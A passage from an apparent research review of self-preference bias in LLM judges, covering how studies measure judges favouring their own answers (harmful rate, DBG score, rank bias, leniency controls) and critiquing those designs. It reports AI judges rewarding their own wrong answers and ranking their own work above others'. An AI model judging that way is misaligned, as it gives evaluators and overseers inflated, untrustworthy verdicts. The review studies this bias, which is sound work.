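The judge chose itself 97 times and was right in 93 of them, so the legitimate ratio is 96%. It was wrong five times and chose itself in four of them, so the harmful rate is 80%. Both figures can be high because the judge was rarely wrong, which makes the same four mistakes a small share of the 97 times it chose itself but most of its five errors.

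The legitimate ratio reflects the rival's quality more than the judge's fairness. A judge that always picked its own answer without reading either one would score 95% in this example. If the judge behaves exactly as before but faces a rival as good as itself, each is right in 50 of the 100 pairs. The judge then picks itself about 49 times when right and 40 times when wrong, so the legitimate ratio falls to 55% while the harmful rate stays at 80%.

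On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate ratio of 97% and a harmful rate of 86%. Its results varied a great deal with the rival:

| Rival | Chose itself, all problems | Harmful rate | Accuracy where one answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 100% | 99% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 73% | 100% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 73% | 100% | 97% |
| Phi-3.5 | 51% | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 100% | 92% |
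| Mistral-Small | 31% | 50% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 53% | 76% |
| Average | 55% | 86% | 92% |

The 86% is an unweighted average of the seven harmful rates, several of which must be based on very few problems. Qwen chose its own answer every time Mistral-7B was right and Qwen was wrong, but its verdicts in that matchup were 98.8% accurate, so this can have happened on at most six of the 500 problems. Against GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, which probably beat Qwen on more problems, Qwen chose its own wrong answer over a correct one about half the time. Pooling all the problems would therefore probably give a figure lower than 86%.

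Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models are mostly justified in preferring their own answers, but are more likely than weaker models to stick with those answers when they are wrong. The first claim is well supported. Across the 11 judges, accuracy at the task correlated with accuracy at judging it, at 0.71 to 0.90 on the three benchmarks. Support for the second varies a lot by model family. On math, the harmful rate rose from 57% for Qwen2.5-7B to 86% for Qwen2.5-72B, but it was only 34% for Llama 3.3 70B, whose legitimate ratio was almost the same as Qwen2.5-72B's. On the knowledge questions, both large models had a harmful rate of 73%.

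Even a harmful rate of 100% doesn't show that a judge favors its own writing, because it may be repeating a mistake it made as a writer. If Qwen works out that the answer is 12 when it is really 15, it will probably accept 12 from anyone. Letting the judges reason before their verdicts lowered the harmful rate, which fits this explanation. Researchers could test it directly by showing the judge another model's solution with the same mistake and checking whether it accepts that one equally often. Without that comparison, it is fair to call the choice harmful, since the judge rewards a wrong answer, but calling it authorship bias would be a guess.

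The design also reveals little about prose. When both answers are correct, a judge can still prefer one for its wording, so a preference for its own style would be easiest to see in these pairs. The two rates exclude them because they have no right verdict. Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues argue that their findings should carry over to subjective tasks, partly because an essay also contains claims that can be true or false. That argument covers the factual part of judging an essay, but it doesn't help determine whether a judge that prefers an AI-written product description is responding to clear writing or to machine style.

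### Grading one criterion at a time

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) addresses part of this problem by comparing a judge's mistakes about its own work with its mistakes about other models' work. Each judge reads one output and one criterion, such as "no commas", and decides whether the output meets it, rather than choosing between texts.

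Twelve models from five families each answered prompts from two benchmarks that a program can check, then graded everyone's answers. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as a rule about commas. From LiveCodeBench, the researchers used 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests in total. For each judge and writer, they measured how often the judge marked criteria as met when the writer had failed them. They divided the judge's rate for its own failures by its average rate for models from other families. A judge that passes 12% of its own failures and 8% of the others' has a ratio of 1.5, and a judge that is equally lenient to everyone has a ratio of 1.

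On IFEval, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant. On LiveCodeBench, most were clearly above 1, and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5 was still the most accurate of the twelve judges, with 97% of its verdicts correct. A small denominator can make the ratio very large. For example, a judge that passes 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own would have a ratio of 20.

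A good programmer's bugs are also harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues checked whether this explained the result by sorting the programs by how accurately all twelve judges graded them. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 among the hardest programs and 7 among easier ones, though it fell to 0 among the easiest. For gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the overall ratio of 6 dropped to 1.1 among the hardest programs, indistinguishable from no bias.

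Two other results suggest that shared mistakes explain some of the preference. The model gpt-oss-120B was more lenient toward GPT-5's failures, with a ratio of 9, than toward its own. When five judges from different families voted, the majority passed GPT-5's failures about 4 times as often as those of unrelated models. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so its failures must have fooled other judges too. GPT-5's leniency toward its own failures was still roughly five times the panel's, and some of that gap may come from GPT-5 misreading a problem the same way when solving it and when judging the solution.

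On IFEval, self-preference was much stronger when judges compared two outputs than when they checked criteria or gave a single score. Most research on AI-written text uses pairwise comparisons, so the rates it reports may overstate how much a judge would favor its own work in other settings.

HealthBench is a set of 5,000 medical conversations with human-written rubrics that cover accuracy and matters such as tone. No program can check these criteria, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five large models in place of a right answer. Relative to that vote, GPT-5 gave itself 4 to 5 extra points out of 100, beyond its general leniency. Six judges were clearly easier on their own failures, while four, including both Llama models, were clearly harder on them.

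The result also depended on which models were on the panel. When the researchers excluded each judge's own model family from the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67. The ratio for gpt-oss-120B, whose own vote had been part of the standard it was measured against, rose from 1.00 (no self-preference) to 1.26.

### Subtracting a panel's verdict

Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues, a different team from Wei-Lin Chen's, used panels to measure self-preference. They also wrote the formula that splits the log-odds of a choice into a quality gap and a bias. Their DBG score (the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge) is the share of comparisons in which a model prefers its own answers, minus the share in which a panel prefers those same answers. If the panel's verdicts reflect quality alone, the score measures the effect of the judge's bias.

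The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the panel and tested judges from other model families. They drew 500 questions from each of three datasets, covering general instructions, German-to-English translation and truthfulness. Two models answered each question, and then each judged the pair in both orders. The researchers averaged each judge's probabilities for the two answers across the orders and counted the answer with the higher average as its choice. The panel's choice was the answer with the most votes. The researchers capped the length of the answers to limit its effect on the verdict.

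In the earlier example, Qwen2.5-72B compared its own answers to general instructions with Llama-3.1-70B's. It chose its own 52.3% of the time and the panel chose them 54.5% of the time, so its DBG score was −2.2 points. Llama chose its own answers in half of the same pairs, while the panel chose them in 45.5%, so Llama's score was +4.5. On 500 questions, 2.2 points is about 11 verdicts, too few to conclude that Qwen is biased against itself.

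Small models had much higher scores. Against Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B only 2.1. Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that larger models are less biased, but the smallest model's score could come from guessing. A panel would rarely prefer the answers of a model with half a billion parameters to those of one with 70 billion. If it did so 5% of the time, a judge that chose at random would have a DBG score of +45. Like the comparison with human readers, the measure counts guessing as bias, and here guessing favors the judge's own answers.

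The same bias also produces a smaller score when one side's answers are much better. For a small bias, the score is roughly the bias in log-odds multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the rate at which the panel chooses the model's answers. Qwen2.5-32B chose itself over Llama 62.8% of the time and the panel chose it 60.2%, a score of 2.6. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model trained from the same base, chose itself 93.0% of the time and the panel chose it 92.4%, a score of 0.6. The first score is about four times the second, but the biases are almost equal in log-odds, at 0.11 and 0.09.

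To test the panel, the researchers asked people to compare 100 pairs of answers by Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. People preferred the larger model's answer 63% of the time, and the panel preferred it 66% of the time. They agreed on 74% of individual pairs. If they had chosen independently at those rates, they would have agreed on 54%, so the panel achieved somewhat less than half of the possible improvement over chance. That is enough to estimate an average over hundreds of questions, but it is weaker support for a bias of two or three points, because the panel's own error could easily be that large. The test also involved only two models from one family, so it did not measure how the panel would treat human writing.

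### Several judges, one answer

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) also uses other models as the comparison, but for each answer separately. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, answered 620 questions that practicing US physicians had submitted to a medical AI service. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst. The answers were shown in random order and without names.

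The study's main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is the average rank the other seven judges gave an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. If the others ranked an answer 4.2 on average and the model that wrote it ranked it third, the bias is +1.2. Since all the judges see the same text, a model gains nothing on this measure just by writing good answers.

The average bias was +1.22 places, and every judge had a positive one. The places in this table follow from the reported biases and win rates:

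| Model | Average place from its own judge | Average place from the other judges | Answer Rank Bias | Wins against other answers, by its own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | 94% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | 57% |
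| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | 60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 19% |

Win rates and raw scores, taken alone, can hide a judge's preference for its own answers. Qwen3.5-122B ranked its own answer above a competitor's only 30% of the time, but the other judges ranked its answers even lower. The judges also scored each answer on five criteria, and GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less on a five-point scale than the other judges did, because it marked all answers strictly. Strictness toward every answer doesn't affect a ranking, and Terra ranked its own answers more than two places higher than the other judges did.

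No answer can rank above first, though, which limits how much bias ranks can show. The other judges placed Claude Opus 5 second on average, so it could gain only about one place by favoring itself, and it gained almost all of that. Its bias might have been as large as GPT-5.6 Sol's if its answers had been worse. The measure also counts some of the bias twice. When a judge moves its own answer up one place, it moves another answer down one. If all eight judges do this, the other judges rank each answer lower than neutral judges would. With eight answers, a judge that raises its own by m places lowers each of the others by m/7 on average, so the measured bias is m + m/7. An average measured bias of 1.22 places then means that judges raised their own answers by about 1.07 places.

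The preference persisted across several versions of the test. In a sample of 100 questions, it was +1.26 when judges ranked the answers without the five criteria. It changed little when judges could see who had written each answer. In 200 simulated patient consultations, it was smaller, between +0.53 and +0.62.

Ansari and colleagues have not yet finished a blind review by physicians, so nobody knows which model's ranking is closest to clinical opinion. GPT-5.6 Sol may be overrating its own answers, which it puts near the top, or the other seven judges may be underrating them. It is also possible that the models have different standards. A model presumably writes the kind of answer it considers good and judges by the same standard, so each would rank its own work higher than the others do, even if none gave any weight to authorship. The physicians' review could not rule out this explanation.

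### Using a panel to find equal answers

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use their panel only to identify answers of about equal quality, not to pick winners. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2,000 answers, by 20 models to 100 questions, on a scale from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. The researchers counted two answers to the same question as equal when their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

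Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones by other models, in both orders. The researchers measured how often the model firmly chose its own answer, meaning it picked that answer both times. They subtracted a baseline, which was how often the model firmly chose a given answer when two other models had written the pair.

| Model | Firmly chose its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference |
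|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74% | 43% | +31 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 57% | 34% | +23 points |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37% | 34% | +4 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12% | 27% | −15 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 42% | −23 points |

Eight models significantly favored their own answers, nine significantly favored others' answers, and three did neither. The researchers also tested whether each model could pick the better answer when two answers' scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Thirteen did so at least 80% of the time. Of these, six favored themselves and four disfavored themselves by more than 8 points, and three were close to neutral. So a model that can recognize a good answer may still be biased for or against its own.

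These results conflict with the medical study, in which every judge favored itself. The two studies used different models, tasks, and standards of comparison. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to decide which answers were equal. If these two judges rate Claude's answers higher than Claude does, many of the "equal" pairs will contain a Claude answer that Claude rates as the weaker one, and Claude will seem biased against itself. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements depend on these two judges.

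The judges were also less precise than the threshold requires. Their scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, but the researchers treated a difference of more than 0.25 as real. Averaging the two scores reduces this noise but doesn't remove it. In a check on 1,000 cases chosen because they were close, three human experts grouped answers that seemed equally good, and the scores agreed with the experts on about 80% of the pairs.

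The researchers intend the baseline to remove a judge's general preferences, such as a taste for long answers, but subtracting it corrects for indecision instead. The baseline covers every pair in both directions, so each pair that the judge decides firmly counts once as a success and once as a failure. It is therefore about half the share of pairs that the judge decides firmly, whatever the judge likes about them. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will beat this baseline without specially favoring its own work. The correction for indecision matters for a model such as Llama-3.2-3B, whose baseline was below 1%, which means its choices depended almost entirely on the order.

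*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of LLM judges, adds human labels to this kind of comparison. It takes a judge's preference for answers from itself or a related model, subtracts the preference in human labels, and then subtracts the same difference for six control judges. If all the figures cover the same comparisons, the human labels cancel out, leaving the judge's rate minus the controls' rate. The baseline then comes entirely from the control models, even though people labeled every pair.

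### When the whole panel leans the same way

A panel works if its members' errors differ. In the formula of Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues, each member has its own bias, and the panel's verdict approaches true quality when those biases are small or average out to zero. Voting helps if one member favors polite answers and another favors blunt ones, but adding members does not help if they all favor polite answers.

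LLM judges often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. Ten such judges provide only about 3.5 independent votes, according to the standard formula n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. Errors were more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, even when they came from different companies. In up to 28% of the comparisons, one system seemed significantly better than another only because the analysis ignored the shared errors.

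*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives an even lower figure, 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes from nine models. Judges beyond the fifth added almost nothing, and the panel did little or no better than its best member. Choosing models from different companies is not a reliable fix, since *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) finds that mixing model families does not by itself make errors independent when the judges all receive the same prompt.

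Pombal and colleagues tested whether judges share errors by looking only at criteria that all twelve writers had failed. Every correct verdict was "not met", so judges could agree on which criteria to pass only by making the same mistakes. The five largest judges agreed on which to pass more than expected by chance on both benchmarks.

Judges from the same model family can also share a bias toward that family's answers. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports this bias in all four families it tested, and found that a panel's make-up changed its decisions. Giving each family equal weight can offset this bias, but it can't correct a preference that every family holds. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) treats the models' common standard and the human standard as two directions and measures the angle between them. Averaging five judges instead of using one brought the models 8 to 10 degrees closer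 to the human ratings. But on one subjective rubric the average was still 78 to 81 degrees away, close to the 90 degrees that would mean no relation. In such cases, adding judges only gives a more precise estimate of the models' standard, not the human one.

A preference for AI-written text is probably of this kind. In the shopping experiment, all five LLMs strongly preferred GPT-4's product descriptions, while people mostly chose the human ones. Suppose a researcher compares a judge that picks the AI version 85% of the time with a panel of three others that do the same. If the three decide independently, their majority picks the AI version 94% of the time. The judge's DBG score would be −9 points, making the judge appear biased toward human writing.

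A panel can therefore show that one model judges its own work differently than other models do, which is what most of these researchers asked. But when the comparison is between human and AI text, the panel's members may all have the bias under investigation, and a researcher who uses their vote as the gold judgment will subtract that bias from the result. Agreement with the panel is then no evidence that an LLM judge is fair to human writers.

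Checkable tasks avoid this problem because a test result doesn't depend on anyone's taste. A researcher could pair human and AI solutions to math problems, keep the pairs in which exactly one is correct, and compare how often the judge picks the AI solution when the human one is correct with how often it picks the human solution when the AI one is correct. If wrong human and AI solutions were equally hard to spot, a higher rate of the first error would indicate a pro-AI bias, at least for math.

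## Pairs matched for quality

If two texts are equally good, an unbiased judge should choose each about half the time, so any steady preference must come from something other than quality. Researchers can therefore measure the bias without having to estimate what an unbiased judge would have chosen.

It is hard to find pairs of texts that are equal in quality. Researchers have treated two texts as equal when both gave correct answers or both gave wrong ones, when human raters or outside models gave them the same score, or when the judge gave them the same score without knowing who wrote them. They can also make a pair from one text, for example by having an LLM rewrite a résumé. Each method matches the texts only on what it measures, so two correct math solutions can still differ in clarity, and two essays with the same rating can differ in ways the rater missed.

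### Equal ratings, unequal texts

Ratings contain errors, and in pairs matched by rating, the errors don't cancel out when one group of texts is better on average than the other. Suppose the AI texts in a collection have an average quality of 8 out of 10 and the human texts an average of 6. Quality within each group and rating errors both have a standard deviation of 1. A researcher picks an AI text and a human text that both received a 7. That score is low for an AI text and high for a human one, so the AI text was probably rated too low and the human text too high. In this example, the best estimate of a text's true quality is halfway between its rating and its group's average, which gives 7.5 for the AI text and 6.5 for the human one.

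Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The hidden gap between the two texts is (1 − r) × the difference between the group averages, where r is the reliability of the ratings, meaning the share of their variation that reflects real differences. Here r is 0.5, so the "equal" texts differ by one point. An unbiased judge that notices the difference will favor the AI text, and the researcher will report a pro-AI bias. If the human texts are better on average, the error favors them instead and can hide a real pro-AI bias. Averaging four independent ratings of each text would raise r to 0.8 and shrink the gap to 0.4 points. A researcher can also choose the pairs with one set of ratings and check with a fresh set that they are still equal.

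A reliability near 0.5 is realistic even for trained raters. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026), three researchers scored 360 feedback messages to programming students on a 10-point rubric. Although they had first practiced together on three batches of 20 messages, agreement between each pair of raters was only 0.55 to 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

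Yang and colleagues face the same problem. They paired answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored about equally, but the correlation between the two scorers' rankings was only 0.66. Their 20 models also range from 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, so some surely write better answers than others. Their main conclusions held when they varied the maximum score gap from 0 to 0.75 points, but a smaller gap makes the scores more equal without making the answers closer in quality. Regression to the mean would make strong models seem to favor themselves and weak ones seem to do the opposite. It can't explain the whole pattern, because Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's average quality and its self-preference, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored well, was the most biased against itself. Regression may still have inflated the self-preference of LongCat-Flash-Chat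 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which also scored well.

Matching on the judge's blind scores is worse, because those scores already contain the bias. Suppose a judge adds a point to every AI text. An AI text worth 6 and a human text worth 7 both receive a 7, so the researcher pairs them. The judge then picks each about half the time and appears fair. A more exact match hides more of the bias. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) matched on the judge's scores in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, but they were measuring how author labels move a judge away from its blind verdict, so the blind verdict was the right starting point.

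### A control for the judge's own mistakes

An answer key removes the rating error, since two wrong answers to a math problem are equally wrong. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, used this to find out why judges choose their own wrong answers. A judge might favor its own work, or it might miss the error and be just as likely to accept another model's wrong answer.

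The judge compares its own answer with a rival's and assigns a probability to each. Roytburg and colleagues average the probability of its own answer over both orders, and then over all the questions, to get the judge's self-preference score. An outside label, from an answer key, a test or a panel of models, marks the better answer to each question. The judge's accuracy is the share of questions on which its own answer is the better one. The bias is the difference:

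bias = self-preference score − accuracy

The difference has two parts. Let W be the average probability the judge gives its own answer when that answer is worse, and B the average when it is better. Then:

bias = (1 − accuracy) × W − accuracy × (1 − B)

Roytburg and colleagues call the first part unearned credit and the second unrecognized merit. Suppose a judge's own answer is better on 80% of questions, and the judge gives it an average probability of 90% when it is better and 50% when it is worse. Its unearned credit is 0.2 × 50, or 10 points, and its unrecognized merit is 0.8 × 10, or 8 points. The bias is the difference, only 2 points, even though the judge prefers its own answer half the time when that answer is worse. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on W, which is close to the rate of harmful self-preference that Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues measured.

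A high W could still come from poor judging. So for each question on which the judge's answer was worse than the rival's, the researchers find other models whose answers were also worse than that rival's. They put one of these control answers in place of the judge's own and ask the judge to compare again. With s for the probability the judge gives the first answer, the result for each question is:

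excess = s(own worse answer, rival's answer) − s(control answer, rival's answer)

If there are several control answers, the second term averages over them. The excess is positive when the judge is more lenient toward its own bad answers than toward other models' bad answers, and a paired t-test shows whether the average excess is larger than chance would produce.

The researchers reran four earlier self-preference experiments this way, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 comparisons. These rows show how much the results vary. The control column is W minus the excess:

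| Judge | Dataset | Probability for own worse answer (W) | Probability for control answer | Excess (points) | Number of worse answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | MATH500 (math) | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH500 (math) | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 | 129 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | MMLU (knowledge) | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval (instructions) | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 | 324 |
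| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval (instructions) | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| GPT-4 | CNN (news summaries) | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |

Llama-3.1-8B chose its own wrong math answers about a third of the time, but it chose other models' wrong answers slightly more often, so the first rate alone isn't evidence of self-preference. Qwen2.5-72B was lenient toward wrong answers in general, and more lenient toward its own. Roytburg and colleagues report that its self-preference fell from 54.1% to 20.0% when they accounted for its general leniency.

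They conclude that the control accounts for 89.6% of measured self-preference overall. With the control, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant, and 44% showed no bias or a bias against the judge's own answers. The 89.6% matches a simple average of the percentage falls across the 50 combinations of judge and dataset other than the news summaries. In this average, Qwen2.5-72B's fall counts as 63% and Llama-3.1-8B's as 114%, since Llama's excess is below zero. Capping each fall at 100% would lower the average to about 85%.

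A large percentage fall can still leave a substantial bias. Llama-3.3-70B's result on the knowledge questions fell by 64%, but this judge gave its own wrong answers odds of 1.9 to 1, compared with 0.73 to 1 for the control answers. Authorship, or something that goes with it, therefore multiplied the odds by about 2.6. The percentage is large mainly because judges often pick wrong answers, whoever wrote them.

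The control also changes which models look biased. For AlpacaEval, Roytburg and colleagues reused the answers and panel verdicts of Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues, who had found that the smallest Qwen model was by far the most biased. That model's preference for a worse answer is almost exactly 50%, whether the answer is its own or another model's, so it was guessing. Measured against Llama-3.1-70B, the larger Qwen models look more biased. The excess was about zero at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, −2.3 points at 3 billion, +3.3 at 7 billion, +9.2 at 14 billion and +11.9 at 32 billion.

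### How far to trust the control

Some samples are very small. Qwen2.5-72B's 20-point excess on math is based on 20 wrong answers, and it ranges from 4.9 points against Mistral-7B to 38.8 against GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model also had excesses of 19.3 points on 50 knowledge questions and 10.3 points on 45 programming tasks, which makes a real effect more likely than the math result alone would.

On AlpacaEval, translation and truthfulness, a panel of three models supplied the labels. Its members agreed with one another at 0.60 to 0.68, on the same kind of scale as the human raters above, so the panel must sometimes have marked the better answer as worse. A strong model's "worse" answers will include more of these mistakes than a weak model's, and a judge is right to pick those answers. This is regression to the mean again, and it could be part of why the excess rises with model size. Roytburg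 and colleagues found that the control models' average win rates had a correlation of 0.85 with the judges' own, which limits the problem but doesn't rule it out. They recommend human labels for future work.

Two wrong answers can also be wrong in different ways, and a judge may find only its own kind of mistake convincing. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the test on math, programming and knowledge questions, using only control answers that made the same mistake as the judge. Llama-3.3-70B still favored its own version by 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B by 7.9, each with a standard error of about 2.5. Llama-3.1-8B showed no such preference. So at least three large models seem to prefer their own version of a mistake to another model's, and agreement about the answer can't explain that.

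The individual figures in this check deserve some caution because they don't exactly match the main results. For example, Gemma-2-27B has a positive excess on all three datasets in the main results, but its average over those datasets in the check, with every control answer included, is −6.8 points.

### Does reasoning before the verdict help?

Wei-Lin Chen and colleagues compared immediate verdicts, verdicts after step-by-step reasoning, and verdicts from models that had learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. On the math and knowledge questions, harmful self-preference was highest without reasoning, lower with step-by-step reasoning and lowest with long reasoning. But the long-reasoning judges were different models that shared only their base model with the others, so they differed in more than the amount of reasoning.

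*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) also supports the use of reasoning. Judges in a thinking mode were more robust to every bias tested, including biases from a text's position, its length and irrelevant details. The biases listed did not include self-preference, though, and a judge less swayed by length could still favor its own answers.

Zhi-Yuan Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models, but the results don't show whether reasoning reduces or increases this bias. QwQ-32B was about as biased as the ordinary model built on the same base. Another model on that base, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, chose its own answers 4.8 points more often than the study's panel did, compared with 2.6 points for the ordinary model. The test had 500 questions, too few for that difference to be conclusive.

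Yang and colleagues tested four models with a strong self-preference and found that asking for an explanation before the verdict sometimes made that preference slightly stronger. It worked better to have the judge choose between the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and to take the majority of the five choices as the verdict. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average, but more than half of the reduction came from one model, LongCat-Flash-Chat.

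Roytburg and colleagues tested reasoning with their control and found only limited evidence that it helps. They describe a rise in self-preference on the knowledge questions, and the judges did support their own wrong answers more often after reasoning. The excess over the control went the other way:

| Judge | W, no reasoning | W, with reasoning | Excess, no reasoning | Excess, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
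| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.5% | 46.0% | +0.3 | −12.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65.4% | 68.2% | +23.3 | +9.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.8% | 48.1% | +10.3 | −4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 60.0% | 69.6% | +12.9 | +10.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.6% | 69.3% | +17.1 | +10.3 |

W rose for four of the five judges and the excess fell for all five. One explanation is that a judge that reasons solves the question again, reaches the same wrong answer, and then accepts that answer no matter who wrote it. That would make the judge worse at spotting errors but no more biased toward its own answers. On math, however, the excess rose for three of the five judges, and Qwen2.5-14B's went from −2.8 to +18.4 points.

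Across all three subjects, the excess was smaller with reasoning in 11 of 15 cases, but the comparison is not clean because the number of wrong answers differed (24 to 145 without reasoning and 102 to 887 with it). Reasoning often seems to reduce the part of the preference that is specific to the judge's own answers, but nobody has yet measured by how much. A better test would give the same judge the same pairs with and without reasoning and run the control both times.

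### Why the control can't detect a preference for AI text

The excess compares one AI answer with another. A judge that strongly preferred all machine-written text to all human text would give its own wrong answer and the control model's wrong answer the same advantage. The subtraction would cancel that advantage and leave an excess of zero, however strong the preference.

The news-summary experiment shows that including human text is not enough to isolate a bias toward AI text. The judge sometimes compared its own summary with a human-written one, but the control comparison set another model's summary against the same human summary. Any preference for AI text raised both probabilities, so GPT-4's negative results in that experiment don't measure how it treats human writers. They may not show a bias against its own summaries either, since the control summaries came from Llama-3.1-405B, DeepSeek-V3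 and Hermes-3-405B, all newer models that may write better summaries.

The control may also hide some self-preference. If judges favor their own text because it is familiar, as Wataoka and colleagues suggest, another model's text can be nearly as familiar, and the control then subtracts part of the effect. Leaving out control models from the judge's own company changed the results little, but models from different companies can also write alike.

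To test for a pro-AI preference, the control answer would have to be a person's:

pro-AI excess = s(AI's worse answer, reference answer) − s(human's worse answer, reference answer)

The AI answer should come from a model other than the judge, or self-preference will affect the result. The reference answer can be written by a person or a machine, as long as it is the same in both comparisons. Suppose a judge gives a 40% probability to its own wrong answer, 40% to another model's and 15% to a student's, all against the same correct solution. Roytburg and colleagues measure the excess of the judge's own answer over the other model's, which is zero here. The pro-AI excess, which compares the other model's answer with the student's, is 25 points.

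Those 25 points would be evidence of bias only if the student's mistake were no easier to spot than the model's. A student may skip a step or leave the problem unfinished, while a model often gives a complete, fluent solution with one false line in the middle. So the researcher would need human and AI answers with the same mistake, or would need to measure how often readers notice each mistake when they don't know who wrote the answer. The human answers would also need to be written without help from AI and match the AI answers in format and approximate length.

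A difference in length alone could distort a comparison of human and AI text. In the feedback study by Binglin Chen and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 averaged 61 words per message, while seven of the nine human teaching assistants averaged between 17 and 37. The study otherwise has much of what a human-text control needs, with human and AI feedback on the same student answers and blind human ratings of every message. The model scored its own feedback higher than the human raters did, and the assistants' feedback lower. But o1 was the only AI writer, so the study can't distinguish a preference for its own text from a preference for AI text in general.

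### Equal averages, unequal spread

An unbiased judge can pass two groups of texts at different rates even when their average quality is the same. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman raised this objection in 1993 against hiring audits, in which applicants with matched qualifications but different ethnic backgrounds apply for the same jobs. Researchers can match the qualifications they know about, but employers also respond to other traits, which may vary more in one group than in the other. If employers hire everyone above some bar, the group with more variation will do better or worse depending on how high the bar is.

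The same can happen with texts. Suppose human and AI texts have the same mean quality, which we can set at 0, and that quality follows a bell curve in both groups. The standard deviation is 1 for the human texts and 0.5 for the AI texts, so the AI texts are more alike. A perfectly fair judge passes every text above a bar. The last column shows a different judge, one that adds half a point to every AI text:

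| Bar | Human texts passed | AI texts passed, fair judge | AI texts passed, biased judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 below the mean | 84% | 98% | 99.9% |
| At the mean | 50% | 50% | 84% |
| 1 above the mean | 16% | 2% | 16% |

The same fair judge seems to favor AI with the low bar and people, by a factor of about seven, with the high bar. This happens because AI texts rarely fall far below the average or rise far above it, so almost all of them pass the low bar and almost none pass the high one. The biased judge is even more misleading, because with the high bar it passes human and AI texts at the same rate and looks fair.

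A direct choice between one human text and one AI text mostly avoids the problem. With these bell curves, each text is the better one half the time, whatever the spreads, so a fair judge still chooses the AI text 50% of the time. The problem returns when a judge measures texts against a fixed standard or selects them for a few places. A magazine that accepts only stories two points above the mean would take about 2% of the human stories and one in 30,000 of the AI ones, even without bias. The problem also returns when a judge compares both texts with the same reference answer, as in the control designed by Roytburg and colleagues, because the reference acts as a fixed standard. If the judge's own wrong answers vary more in how convincing they are than the control answers do, a few of them may beat the reference even though the averages are equal.

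Binglin Chen and colleagues offer some evidence that AI text can be less variable in quality than human text. In their study, o1 and three of nine teaching assistants wrote feedback on each of 90 student answers in an introductory programming course. Human raters, who didn't know which messages came from o1, gave 8 points or more out of 10 to 79% of o1's messages and 62% of the assistants'. Scores for the assistants' messages were also more spread out. A judge that passed every message with 8 points or more would correctly pass a larger share of the AI feedback.

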